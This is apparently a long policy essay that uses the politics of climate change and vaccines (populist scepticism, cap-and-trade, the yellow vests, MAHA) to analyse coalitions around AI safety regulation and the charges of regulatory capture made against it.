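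Huber found that people with strongly populist attitudes were less likely to believe that humans cause climate change, and more likely to say that measures to protect the environment had gone too far. The link remained when Huber compared people who were alike in party, left-right position, education, income, authoritarianism and trust in other people, among other things. It was about equally strong on the left and the right. Moving from the least to the most populist attitudes changed the predicted answers substantially, but less than moving from one end of the left-right scale to the other. The effect was small on a question that set economic growth against the environment.

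Huber controlled for trust in people generally, not trust in scientists. *From populism to climate scepticism* (Huber, Greussing and Eberl, 2022) examined attitudes towards science using Austrian election survey data. It found that populists held more negative attitudes towards both political institutions and science, and that these attitudes connected populism to climate scepticism. In Austria, distrust of science therefore seems to be part of how populism produces scepticism, rather than a competing explanation that should be controlled for. However, a statistical model of survey answers can't prove which attitude came first.

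Populism may also be blamed for climate denial that stems from other views populists often hold. *Right-Wing Populism and Climate Change Denial* (Jylhä, 2020) found that, in samples of 1,587 and 909 people, the strongest predictor of climate denial was a set of exclusionary and anti-egalitarian preferences, such as opposition to multiculturalism and feminism. Someone with those preferences may reject climate policy because it comes from a cultural camp they oppose, whatever they think about elites in general.

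The American pattern is different again. In Populism Observer's *Interview #38 — Populism and Climate Change* (2020), Huber described a follow-up study in which populist Democrats were more concerned about climate change than other Democrats and more willing to support far-reaching policies, while populist Republicans dismissed climate change and opposed the policies. Where the parties disagree openly, populism seems to strengthen the position a voter's party already holds. The corrupt elite can be oil companies to a populist Democrat and climate scientists to a populist Republican.

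*Populism's Many Faces* (Kim, Henry and colleagues, 2025) measured distrust of different elites separately among 28,363 people in 26 countries. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how good or bad the effects of climate change would be for the world. Those who distrusted universities were less worried, while those who distrusted business and the national parliament were more worried. People hostile to foreign imports, immigration and international organisations were also less worried, as were people in countries whose parties were more nationalist. The survey was done only once, and someone can accept that warming is harmful and still oppose a carbon tax. Even so, it is some of the clearest evidence that "distrust of elites" is too broad a category to predict how people view an expert warning.

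### The cap-and-trade fight of 2009 and 2010

Republican politicians backed climate action before their voters turned against it. The favoured policy was cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions, issues permits that add up to the limit, and lets companies buy and sell them. Firms that can cut pollution cheaply sell their spare permits to firms that can't. In 1990, President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed a law that used cap and trade against acid rain.

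In 2003 Senators John McCain, a Republican, and Joe Lieberman, a Democrat, brought a cap-and-trade bill for greenhouse gases to a Senate vote and lost 55 to 43. McCain still supported cap-and-trade when he ran for president in 2008. That same year Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, appeared with the Democratic Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, in a television advertisement calling for action on climate change.

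Congress came closest to a national limit on greenhouse gas emissions with the American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman–Markey after its two Democratic sponsors. The House passed it 219 to 212 on 26 June 2009, with eight Republicans voting for it and 44 Democrats voting against. If those eight Republicans had voted no, the bill would have failed 211 to 220, so its sponsors needed a few Republican votes even with a large Democratic majority.

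In the Senate, supporters of cap and trade needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a bill. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the main Republican negotiating a Senate version, withdrew in April 2010. In July the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on cap and trade without holding a vote.

Republican primaries that year seemed to confirm that supporting climate action was politically dangerous. Bob Inglis, a South Carolina congressman who accepted the science and had proposed a carbon tax, lost his runoff by more than two to one. Mike Castle of Delaware, one of the eight who had voted for Waxman–Markey, lost the Senate nomination to Christine O'Donnell, who was backed by the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement.

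Both defeats had causes besides climate. Inglis had voted against Waxman–Markey, and he had angered conservatives by supporting the 2008 bank bailout. Castle was a moderate on many subjects. Of the eight Republicans who voted for the bill, he was the only one to lose a primary in 2010. Mark Kirk of Illinois won his party's nomination for the Senate, but only after promising to oppose cap and trade there. Kirk's case probably shows better than Castle's how a party can discipline its politicians with only a few visible defeats, if the others can save themselves by changing position.

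Activists and donors also helped enforce this discipline. Americans for Prosperity, a group founded with money from the industrialists Charles and David Koch, asked candidates to pledge to oppose any climate law that raised net government revenue. A congressman's fear of his voters is hard to separate from his fear of donors who might fund an opponent.

### Skocpol's explanation and the objections to it

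*Naming the Problem* (2013), by the political scientist Theda Skocpol, is the most influential account of the defeat of cap-and-trade. It argued that environmental groups had built an alliance of insiders and neglected to organise the public. Several of the largest groups had joined companies such as Duke Energy and General Electric in the US Climate Action Partnership, which worked out a cap-and-trade plan before Congress took it up. The groups offered concessions, including free permits for industries that would bear high costs, and expected business support to bring Republican votes.

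Skocpol thought the insiders had misread the Republican Party. By 2009, Republican members of Congress had more to fear from conservative activists, broadcasters and donors than from power company executives. She dated the shift on climate among Republican voters to about 2007, soon after Gore's film, so by her account the insiders were bargaining for congressional votes that were already disappearing.

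Environmental groups addressed the public mostly through advertising and polls. Skocpol contrasted this with Health Care for America Now, an alliance of unions and community groups that organised in many states for Barack Obama's health reform, which passed in March 2010. The health campaigners could also offer people insurance, while few voters could say what cap and trade would do for them. Skocpol preferred a version that would charge polluters for permits and return the money to citizens in equal payments, so people would have a personal reason to defend the law.

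Joseph Romm, a former energy official who wrote a widely read climate blog, objected that this put too little blame on Obama, who had put health care first and never campaigned as hard for the climate bill. If Romm is right, a better grassroots campaign might have made little difference without a president willing to use his political influence to pass the bill.

Geography is a more serious problem for Skocpol's comparison of climate policy with health reform. Health reform divided Congress mainly by party, and Democrats briefly had the 60 senators they needed. Climate policy also divided Democrats, because some came from states that mined coal or relied on it for power. Marches in Boston would not have changed the vote of a senator from West Virginia. Skocpol would presumably answer that campaigners should have organised in West Virginia, but it is hard to recruit people whose jobs depend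 on coal to support a carbon cap.

Other critics point to the economy. Unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009, and opponents could call the bill an energy tax. Health reform passed in the same downturn, which weakens this objection but doesn't refute it, because promised insurance may appeal to people who have just lost their jobs.

Later events complicate both sides' arguments. The largest climate law in American history, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, came not from a mass movement but from private bargaining between the Democratic Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, and Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia. It relied on subsidies rather than a cap and passed without any Republican votes. In 2025 a Republican Congress ended or cut short many of its tax credits. Insiders could pass a law by bargaining, but it didn't have enough organised support to survive a change of government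 intact.

Skocpol compared one successful campaign with one that failed, and the two differed in too many ways to be sure which difference decided the outcome. She is plainly right that the business allies failed to deliver Republican votes, but nobody knows whether she is also right that a larger popular movement would have delivered them.

### The yellow vests and the problem of cost

A government can also have to drop a climate policy without any dispute over the science. In November 2018, French drivers wearing yellow high-visibility vests began blocking roads and roundabouts to protest a planned rise in fuel taxes, which included a higher carbon tax. Many lived in small towns or the countryside and could not get to work without driving. The government cancelled the increase in December.

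The protesters' populist complaint was easy to understand. President Emmanuel Macron's government had recently replaced the general wealth tax with a narrower tax on property, and now it wanted more money from drivers of old diesel cars. In his interview with Populism Observer, Huber said the yellow vests did not oppose climate policy as such but wanted a say in how it was made. Better communication of the science would not have helped much, since a commuter can accept every finding of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and still be unable to afford fuel.

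Huber suggested pairing a carbon tax with income tax cuts, or giving citizens' assemblies a role in designing the policy. Skocpol's equal payments follow a similar logic. But compensation wins support only if people believe in it. In *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022), the economists Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre asked French people about a carbon tax whose revenue would go to all adults in equal shares. Most rejected it, and they overestimated how much they would lose. People who distrust a government will doubt its promise of a refund, perhaps reasonably.

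### Where AI resembles climate change and where it differs

Climate politics gives some reason to doubt that left-right agreement on AI will last. In 2008 a Republican presidential nominee and a former Republican Speaker wanted action on climate change, but within two years hardly any prominent Republican would call for it. An appearance by Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon at the same event is no stronger a guarantee of lasting agreement. Trump has since dismissed AI danger as a hoax, giving Republicans a cue from their own side. Merkley and Stecula's findings suggest that Republicans might also turn against AI safety policy if Democratic leaders made it one of their party's main causes.

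Bannon's position differs from McCain's in one respect. McCain largely accepted the Democrats' case for action, so when Republicans turned against Gore, they turned against McCain's reasons too. Bannon has his own enemy, the tech owners, and his listeners can want AI companies restrained without thinking they have conceded anything to Democrats. Kim and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging, because distrust of business was associated with more concern about climate change.

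An industry's unpopularity is not enough to get it regulated. Americans have never been fond of oil companies, yet the cap-and-trade bill failed. Oil companies could present themselves as defenders of cheap petrol and local jobs. AI companies can promise growth and victory over China, but it is harder for them to speak on behalf of workers, because many workers expect AI to replace them.

A larger difference between climate and AI is who gives the warnings. Oil executives spent years casting doubt on climate science, so a voter who distrusted them had a reason to believe the scientists. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run companies that build AI, have themselves called for a slowdown. A voter who distrusts them might decide that the danger must be real if even they admit it, or she might suspect a sales pitch or an attempt to burden smaller competitors. The climate studies offer little help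 in predicting which reaction to expect, because they did not examine an industry that warned the public about its own product.

Skocpol's argument also applies to AI policy. If AI laboratories and safety groups negotiated a bill together, they would repeat much of the US Climate Action Partnership's strategy, and opponents could easily accuse them of regulatory capture. The laboratories' support might win some votes in Congress, but it would probably not sway a Republican worried about a primary.

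Some opposition to AI may be harder for party leaders to change, though nobody has tested this. Tesler's comparison with evolution suggests that beliefs rooted in something other than political news do not shift much when politicians change their minds. A Christian who thinks it blasphemous to build a mind greater than the human one may keep that view whatever Trump says, as others keep their doubts about evolution. The same could be true of a parent who has seen what a chatbot wrote to a child.

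Whether AI regulation would provoke a backlash like the yellow vest protests depends on which rules Congress considers. Testing and incident reporting would cost a few very rich companies money, and most people would never notice. A long pause or a ban would be closer to the French fuel tax if it took away tools that people rely on at work. A small business owner who lost those tools would have a real grievance, without tech billionaires having to invent one.

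## Vaccine politics: what happens when distrust unites left and right

Vaccine refusal is a closer parallel to an alliance like that of Sanders and Bannon than climate scepticism is, because climate scepticism in the United States became concentrated in one party, while vaccine refusal was for a long time not tied to either. Parents who preferred natural medicine and voters who disliked government mandates refused the same vaccines, and many of them distrusted drug companies. In both Italy and the United States, politicians who had courted these groups later ran the national health department and had to decide which experts to listen to.

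### Refusal before Covid

American states require vaccinations for school, but many let parents opt out for personal or religious reasons. In California, opting out was common in some rich, liberal places, such as Marin County, near San Francisco. Renée DiResta, then a new mother in the city, asked local politicians to end these exemptions but, according to *Convergence on Coercion*, found "no momentum for change". Then a measles outbreak began at Disneyland in December 2014 and infected 131 Californians.

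Six months later the governor signed a law that removed the personal belief exemption. In *A Decade After Disneyland*, DiResta credits its passage to a bipartisan coalition of legislators who trusted polls and science over online anger, though Democrats supplied most of the votes. The opposition was at least as mixed. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an anti-vaccine activist and then a Democrat, came to California to fight the bill and recruited the Nation of Islam, a Black religious movement.

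National polls showed only a modest gap between the parties. In 2009 the Pew Research Center found that 71 percent of Republicans and the same share of Democrats wanted childhood vaccination to be compulsory. By 2014 support was 65 percent among Republicans and 76 percent among Democrats.

Some of the doubt about vaccines came from distrust of drug companies. *The Politics of Covid Vaccine Hesitancy and Opposition* cites a June 2019 poll of 2,000 American adults in which 45 percent had doubts about vaccine safety. Past wrongdoing by drug companies tied with online articles as the most common reason. The paper adds that well-educated vaccine sceptics did not necessarily share the right's belief in a "deep state", so they could agree with right-wing sceptics about drug companies but not about the government.

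### From claims about harm to claims about liberty

Vaccine opponents had long argued mainly that vaccines cause harm. In *Facebook Pages, the “Disneyland” Measles Outbreak, and Promotion of Vaccine Refusal* (2020), the systems engineer David Broniatowski and his colleagues traced how this changed in posts on 204 Facebook pages from October 2009 to October 2019. Discussion of vaccine safety fell over the decade (a rank correlation with time of −0.61), while discussion of civil liberties rose, though less steadily (0.33).

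Activity on pages that presented vaccine refusal as a civil right jumped three times. The first jump came in January 2015, with the Disneyland measles outbreak, and the second in April 2016, with *Vaxxed*, a film by Andrew Wakefield, the former doctor whose discredited 1998 paper linked the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to autism. The third, in January 2019, was strongest on pages named after states, such as "Michigan for Vaccine Choice". These pages told readers which state bills to support or oppose.

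The pages also came to resemble each other. According to the Communication Initiative's summary of the study, pages devoted to vaccine safety ended up posting no more about safety than other pages did.

A liberty argument suits a coalition whose members oppose vaccines for different reasons. One parent may fear autism and another may distrust all manufactured medicine, and scientists can test both claims and find them false. But both parents can agree that the state should not force them to vaccinate their children, and no study of side effects can refute that. Broniatowski said in George Washington University's *Vaccine Opposition Online Uniting Around ‘Civil Liberties’ Argument* (2020) that the argument lets opponents "sidestep the science". It also gives them a simple request to make of legislators, who need only vote against a mandate or repeal one.

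The Facebook data record what page owners posted, and their readers may have refused vaccines for other reasons. California's law probably caused some of the shift, since opponents had more reason to talk about compulsion after a large state tightened its vaccine requirements.

### Populist voters and vaccine doubt in Europe

Some European populists on both the left and the right were sceptical of vaccines. France's National Front questioned mandatory vaccination, and Greece's left-wing Syriza government proposed letting parents opt out. In *Populist politics and vaccine hesitancy in Western Europe*, Jonathan Kennedy (2019) tested whether populism and vaccine scepticism went together more generally. He compared the populist vote in 14 countries at the 2014 European elections with a 2015 survey of about 1,000 people in each country.

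Where populists won more votes, more people said that vaccines were not important for children (a correlation of 0.79) or not effective (0.72). The correlation with believing that vaccines were unsafe was weaker (0.50) and just missed statistical significance. Counting left-wing and right-wing populists together made all three correlations stronger.

With only 14 countries, he could not control statistically for other differences between them. National totals also don't show which people have doubts. In France, 41 percent of people had concerns about vaccine safety, while the National Front won 25 percent of the vote, so many of the doubters must have voted for another party or not voted.

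*The politics of vaccine hesitancy in Europe* (Stoeckel, Carter and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with 2019 data and mostly did not find the pattern.

| Countries and data | Measure of doubt | Correlation with populist vote | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 countries, 2014–15 (Jonathan Kennedy) | Vaccines not important | 0.79 | 0.45 to 0.93 |
| 14 countries, 2014–15 (Jonathan Kennedy) | Vaccines unsafe | 0.50 | −0.04 to 0.81 |
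| Same 14 countries, 2019 (Stoeckel and colleagues) | Index of five questions | 0.44 | −0.12 to 0.79 |
| 28 countries, 2019 (Stoeckel and colleagues) | Index of five questions | 0.13 | −0.26 to 0.48 |

The intervals are so wide that the third row doesn't really contradict the first two. But the fourth row makes it hard to claim that, across Europe as a whole, vaccine doubt is more common where populist parties are stronger.

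Stoeckel and colleagues then looked at the 27,524 individuals in the survey. People's position on the left-right scale was hardly related to their vaccine hesitancy. People were more hesitant if they were not worried by the rise of parties protesting against traditional elites, or if they thought globalisation threatened their country's identity. The question about protest parties is a rough measure of anti-elite feeling, because people might be unworried by these parties for other reasons.

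*Vaccine Hesitancy and Political Populism* (Recio-Román, Recio-Menéndez and Román-González, 2021), by another team apparently using the same survey, found more vaccine hesitancy in countries whose citizens had more populist attitudes. It measured attitudes instead of votes, which may explain why its country-level result was more positive. Populist attitudes seem to predict vaccine hesitancy better than any party's electoral success does.

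### Overconfidence and the wish to put non-experts in charge

Some people who doubt vaccines also think they know as much as doctors. *Why vaccine opponents think they know more than medical experts* (Motta, Sylvester and Callaghan, 2018) describes a survey of about 1,300 Americans from December 2017. Just over a third thought they knew at least as much as doctors about the causes of autism. Of those who scored worst on a test of autism knowledge, 62 percent rated themselves at least equal to both doctors and scientists, compared with 15 percent of those who scored best.

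Thirty percent of people who thought they knew more than medical experts strongly supported letting parents send unvaccinated children to public schools, compared with 16 percent of other people. The first group was also more likely to want non-experts, such as celebrities, to have a strong role in making vaccine policy. That preference is close to what Mede and Schäfer call decision-making sovereignty.

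McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, object that the study was circular. Its autism test included a question about the supposed link with the MMR vaccine, and anyone who got that wrong would naturally oppose the vaccine. The researchers surveyed 537 British adults in January 2022 and asked how sure they were of each answer on a science test. Vaccine sceptics knew less, but they were also less confident. However, 93 percent of the sample had received a Covid vaccine, so the survey provides little evidence about committed refusers.

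The two surveys also measured different things. A person can be unsure of her own knowledge of biology and still think doctors know no more than she does. If that is common, sceptics' main problem with experts would be distrust, and teaching them more science would do little to change their minds.

### How Covid divided the parties

Covid turned a modest party gap over vaccines into a large one. Pew found that by late August 2021, 86 percent of Democrats had received at least one dose, compared with 60 percent of Republicans. The economist Jacob Wallace and his colleagues compared deaths among registered voters in Ohio and Florida with the number expected from earlier years. Once every adult could get a vaccine, the excess death rate was 43 percent higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The researchers did not know which individuals were vaccinated, so other differences in behaviour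 may explain part of the gap in deaths.

The division spread to childhood vaccines. Pew found that Republican support for requiring the MMR vaccine to attend public school fell from 79 percent in 2019 to 57 percent in 2023, while Democratic support barely changed (86 and 85 percent). Over the same years, the share of all Americans who thought the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks stayed at 88 percent. Many Republicans had apparently come to oppose the mandate while still thinking the vaccine worthwhile, a position in line with the liberty argument.

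Less reassuringly, Gallup found that the share of Republicans who called it extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children fell from 52 percent in 2019 to 26 percent in 2024.

Repeated surveys like these can't show whether Republicans became sceptical or sceptics joined the party, and both probably happened. Nor were voters simply following their party's leaders. Trump's government had paid to develop Covid vaccines, and when he recommended them at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of his supporters booed. DiResta gives more weight to activists, who were already discussing in January 2020 how to use the pandemic to discredit vaccines in general.

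### Five Star in government

Italy's Five Star Movement refused to call itself left or right. Its politicians raised doubts about vaccine safety while MMR coverage fell from 90 percent in 2013 to 85 percent in 2016. Measles cases then rose from 840 in 2016 to about 5,000 in 2017. Jonathan Kennedy mentions the argument that the movement caused the fall in coverage, but nobody has measured its effect.

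In 2017 Italy's centre-left government raised the number of compulsory childhood vaccinations from four to ten and barred unvaccinated children from nursery schools. The Five Star Movement said it preferred persuasion to compulsion. In 2018 it won more votes than any other party and formed a government with the League, a nationalist party whose leader, Matteo Salvini, called the ten vaccines useless and often dangerous.

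The new majority came close to undoing the law. In August 2018 the Senate voted to suspend the school requirement for a year. The government backed down after doctors and head teachers objected. It let parents vouch for their children's vaccinations in writing until March 2019 and then enforced the rule. A Five Star bill would have made vaccination compulsory only where coverage fell too low, but it never passed.

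In December 2018 the Five Star health minister, Giulia Grillo (no relation to Beppe), dismissed and replaced the appointed members of the Higher Health Council, the ministry's scientific advisory body. But the vaccine mandate was still in force when the coalition collapsed in August 2019, and measles vaccination coverage was about 94 percent. Voters had seen in a recent epidemic why the mandate existed, and Five Star, with a third of the national vote, had many supporters who routinely vaccinated their children.

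### Make America Healthy Again in government

Robert Kennedy ended his independent presidential campaign in August 2024 and endorsed Trump. His movement, Make America Healthy Again (MAHA), brought together people who opposed vaccines, people who wanted fewer chemicals in food, and people still angry about pandemic restrictions. *MAHA’s Future Uncertain Following Midterm Blowout and Kennedy “Betrayal”* (Bragman, 2026) calls the movement instrumental in Trump's victory. Trump made Kennedy health secretary.

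In June 2025 Kennedy fired all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the experts who advise the government on vaccines, and chose replacements. The committee's recommendations affect what insurers cover and which vaccines poor children get free. *What You Need to Know About Changes to Childhood Vaccines* (Lee, 2025) reports that the new panel soon recommended against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. In January 2026 the government overhauled the childhood vaccine schedule.

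Medical organisations sued, arguing that the new members lacked qualifications and that their recommendations contradicted the evidence. A federal court blocked the new schedule and the appointments in March, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). At an appeal hearing in October, the government complained that the committee could not meet because the court might block any new members too, as Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*. The order may not last, as one appeal judge could not tell what legal authority it rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

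Meanwhile, more decisions are waiting to be made. Rochelle Walensky, a former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said nobody was deciding whether to offer infants an extra early measles dose during the current outbreak. Medical societies have published their own advice, which Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called "a Band-Aid". The health department is taking nominations for new members until the end of December 2026.

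Pesticides divided the movement from the president it had helped elect. Many MAHA activists want limits on glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, while farmers who rely on it are an important Republican constituency. A government commission led by Kennedy raised concerns about pesticides in May 2025, but its September strategy proposed no new restrictions. *Pesticide lobby touts MAHA report rollback as its biggest win of 2025* (Malkan, 2026) reports that the pesticide industry's trade group later called its campaign to influence the commission its "most significant accomplishment" of the year.

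Activists then petitioned for the dismissal of Lee Zeldin, head of the Environmental Protection Agency. Zeldin promised a MAHA agenda, but it had still not appeared seven months later, the Associated Press reported in *EPA promised a Make America Healthy Again agenda* (2026). Trump also decided to expand glyphosate production. When he tried to calm the movement, he pleased neither side. A farm lobbyist confronted him in the Oval Office over an executive order on pesticides, according to Raw Story's *'Shocking' Oval Office clash revealed as Trump's split with MAHA bursts open* (2026). *Trump tried to appease MAHA's fury over Roundup. It backfired* (Horn-Muller, 2026) found MAHA voters more disenchanted than before.

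In October, activists published a scorecard accusing the administration of breaking most of its basic promises. Bragman counts 24 MAHA candidates who lost in the November midterms. Republicans did badly almost everywhere, so the defeats don't show that voters rejected MAHA in particular. PhillyVoice's *MAHA suffered heavy losses in the 2026 midterms* (2026) notes that many Americans still support MAHA's policies and its supporters still hold powerful posts. Lim's *The fight for MAHA's soul* (2026) raises the possibility that Kennedy will run for president again.

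The movement got much further on vaccines than on pesticides. Kennedy could change vaccine policy through his own power to hire and fire, but to restrict pesticides he needed another agency to write rules opposed by a group that Trump also depended on. Activists were also asking that agency to weigh scientific evidence and restrict an industry while Kennedy, their leader, was dismantling a body that weighed evidence about vaccines.

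### Who would judge the evidence on AI

Shared distrust was enough for Kennedy's allies to win appointments and remove advice, but it gave them little guidance on choosing new experts whom doctors and courts would accept. The evidence for this is imperfect, because a court stopped the new committee before anyone could see how it would work over several years. The coalition was able to choose advisers who agreed on some decisions, but a panel that only one side trusts can't settle many disputes.

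AI safety policy depends heavily on expert judgment. If a law forbids releasing any frontier model that would substantially help an amateur build a biological weapon, someone has to test the model and decide what counts as substantial help. Bannon's followers may distrust university scientists, Sanders's may distrust company laboratories, and both may distrust a federal agency run by the other party. Congress is already divided over who should do the testing.

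Refusing industry money may not be enough to earn trust. DiResta's group turned down a grant from a drug company to protect its independence, and opponents called its members "pharma shills" anyway. AI auditors can expect similar accusations, no matter who funds them. Publishing their methods might help more, at least with people willing to read them. Walensky described a project that publishes how it searches for and reviews vaccine studies, so that others can check its conclusions.

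AI testers also have fewer defenders than vaccine advisers. The vaccine committee dates from 1964, and when Kennedy replaced its members, established medical societies had the money and standing to sue and to issue substitute advice. Few organisations could do the same for a new AI testing agency. Legislators could partly protect such an agency by setting qualifications and fixed terms for its members in law, though that would also make bad appointees harder to remove.

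Opponents of AI rules can also appeal to liberty. In 2025 Montana passed a "right to compute" law that limits the state's power to restrict private use of computing. A politician can oppose AI rules on these grounds without disputing any finding about what a frontier model can do.

Italy's experience is more encouraging for supporters of AI rules, because a populist government kept a vaccine mandate it had campaigned against. But the mandate was already in force, and Italians had just lived through an epidemic of a disease that doctors understood well. Supporters of a new AI law would have to persuade people of dangers that most have never seen.

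## The argument that AI safety is an elite scheme

Vaccine opponents called Renée DiResta's group "pharma shills", and people who campaign for AI safety rules hear similar accusations. An anti-establishment argument is an argument for or against a policy that rests on who benefits or who is behind it, with an elite as the culprit. Opponents of AI safety policy make four of them:

- **Regulatory capture:** AI companies want rules that shut out smaller rivals.
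- **Hidden network:** donors from effective altruism quietly steer policy.
- **Hype:** companies talk about catastrophe because it makes their product sound powerful. Critics on the left often make this charge.
- **Hoax:** the danger is an invention.

People often make several of these charges at once, although they don't fit together well. Companies would seek regulatory capture only if they could afford to follow the rules. But ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported that when Trump called AI danger a hoax in September 2026, he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". If regulation would ruin the companies asking for it, that is some reason to think they mean what they say.

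### From SB 1047 to the "hoax" posts

The charge of regulatory capture was already common in 2023. That October the computer scientist Andrew Ng said that some large tech companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify.

The first big legislative fight was over SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused severe harm.

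Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would hurt startups. Critics also attacked the bill's sponsors, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had received grants from Open Philanthropy, the largest effective altruist funder. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that tested AI systems for safety, so opponents said he would profit from mandatory audits. He gave up his stake in the company.

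Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, but he did not accuse anyone of a scheme.

David Sacks made the best-known version of the capture charge in October 2025, when he was Trump's AI adviser. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay about his fear of AI. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. Amodei answered that Anthropic sold its models to tens of thousands of startups and had no reason to harm them. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had just supported, spared smaller companies.

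On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down and for more government oversight. Sacks told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He accused them of wanting an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and opposed any approval process for new models. He also questioned the independence of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

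Within days, Sacks also alleged a hidden network. Basu reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure had set off the new calls for reform.

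Trump went further on 14 September, posting that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. According to Basu, Trump grouped the warnings with climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments.

Amodei published a more detailed plan on 30 November. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists the plan's main proposals as mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and evaluators working inside the laboratories. Companies would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. On the same day, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

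Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture. He argued that its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

### What Stigler and Yandle would expect

Sacks's argument has a respectable source in economics. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A firm can gain from subsidies, fixed prices, barriers to new competitors, and restrictions on substitutes for its product. One of his examples was the truck weight limits that American states set in the 1930s, which helped the railways.

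Stigler attributed this to the way such rules benefit a few firms while spreading the costs over everyone else. A railway that stands to gain millions will hire lobbyists, while a shopper who pays a few cents more for goods shipped by train probably won't find out why.

The columnist Timothy Carney is closer to Stigler than Sacks is. "Capture" suggests that an industry takes over a once-independent regulator. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argues that big business does not need to capture these rules because it originated them.

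Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added moral campaigners to the account in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers wanted the same laws because they could sell illegally while legal shops were closed. Politicians could give the Baptists' reasons in public and accept support from both groups.

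Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory of regulation to AI in a June 2023 essay. In his account, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared the technology, and the bootleggers were executives who would profit from restrictions on rivals. He expected the bootleggers to get what they wanted.

But the Baptists in Yandle's account can be both sincere and right. A Sunday ban may reduce drunkenness even if a smuggler profits from it. The account is more useful as a warning about the details of a law, because profiteers care about those details and campaigners may not notice them. A standard example is the rule, issued after the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, that in effect made new coal power stations install pollution scrubbers even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while producers of high-sulphur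 coal wanted to stop power companies from switching to low-sulphur coal.

Investors who oppose AI rules can be bootleggers too, because they may profit from the policy they favor. Andreessen's firm owns stakes in AI companies that would have to comply with the rules. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks had kept investments in hundreds of companies with ties to AI while serving in the White House, although he denied any conflict of interest. If a financial interest is enough to discredit a position on AI rules, almost no one in the industry has a credible one.

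### Which companies fought which bills

If large AI companies were using safety rules to keep out competitors, the rules should cost small firms proportionally more, cover firms small enough to be hurt, and have the support of large companies.

The cost part of the argument is sound. Suppose complying with a law costs any company $10 million a year. A laboratory with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while a startup with $20 million would spend half. A size threshold changes this. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If compliance still cost $10 million, the smallest company subject to all the duties would spend 2 percent of its revenue, and the startup would avoid most or all of the cost.

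A company trying to eliminate startups would be unlikely to make that choice. SB 1047's $100 million threshold would also have exempted nearly all startups.

Startups did have a better objection to SB 1047, though. Many of them build their products on open models that larger companies such as Meta release for free. If the developer of an open model could be liable for what other people did with it, the developer might stop releasing it, and startups would lose the models they rely on even though the law did not apply to small firms.

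The lobbying record does not fit the charge of regulatory capture well. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that it would drive talent out of California and that the federal government should deal with the risks the bill covered. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported the bill. Anthropic first asked for changes that weakened it, got several of them, and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it.

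Sacks's charge fits Anthropic better than it fits the industry as a whole. But even in Anthropic's case, a simple profit motive doesn't easily explain why the company backed laws that applied to itself and exempted most of its potential competitors. The laws might still benefit Anthropic indirectly, though that wouldn't make them bad laws. They could require OpenAI and Meta to follow practices that Anthropic had already adopted, or improve Anthropic's reputation with cautious business customers.

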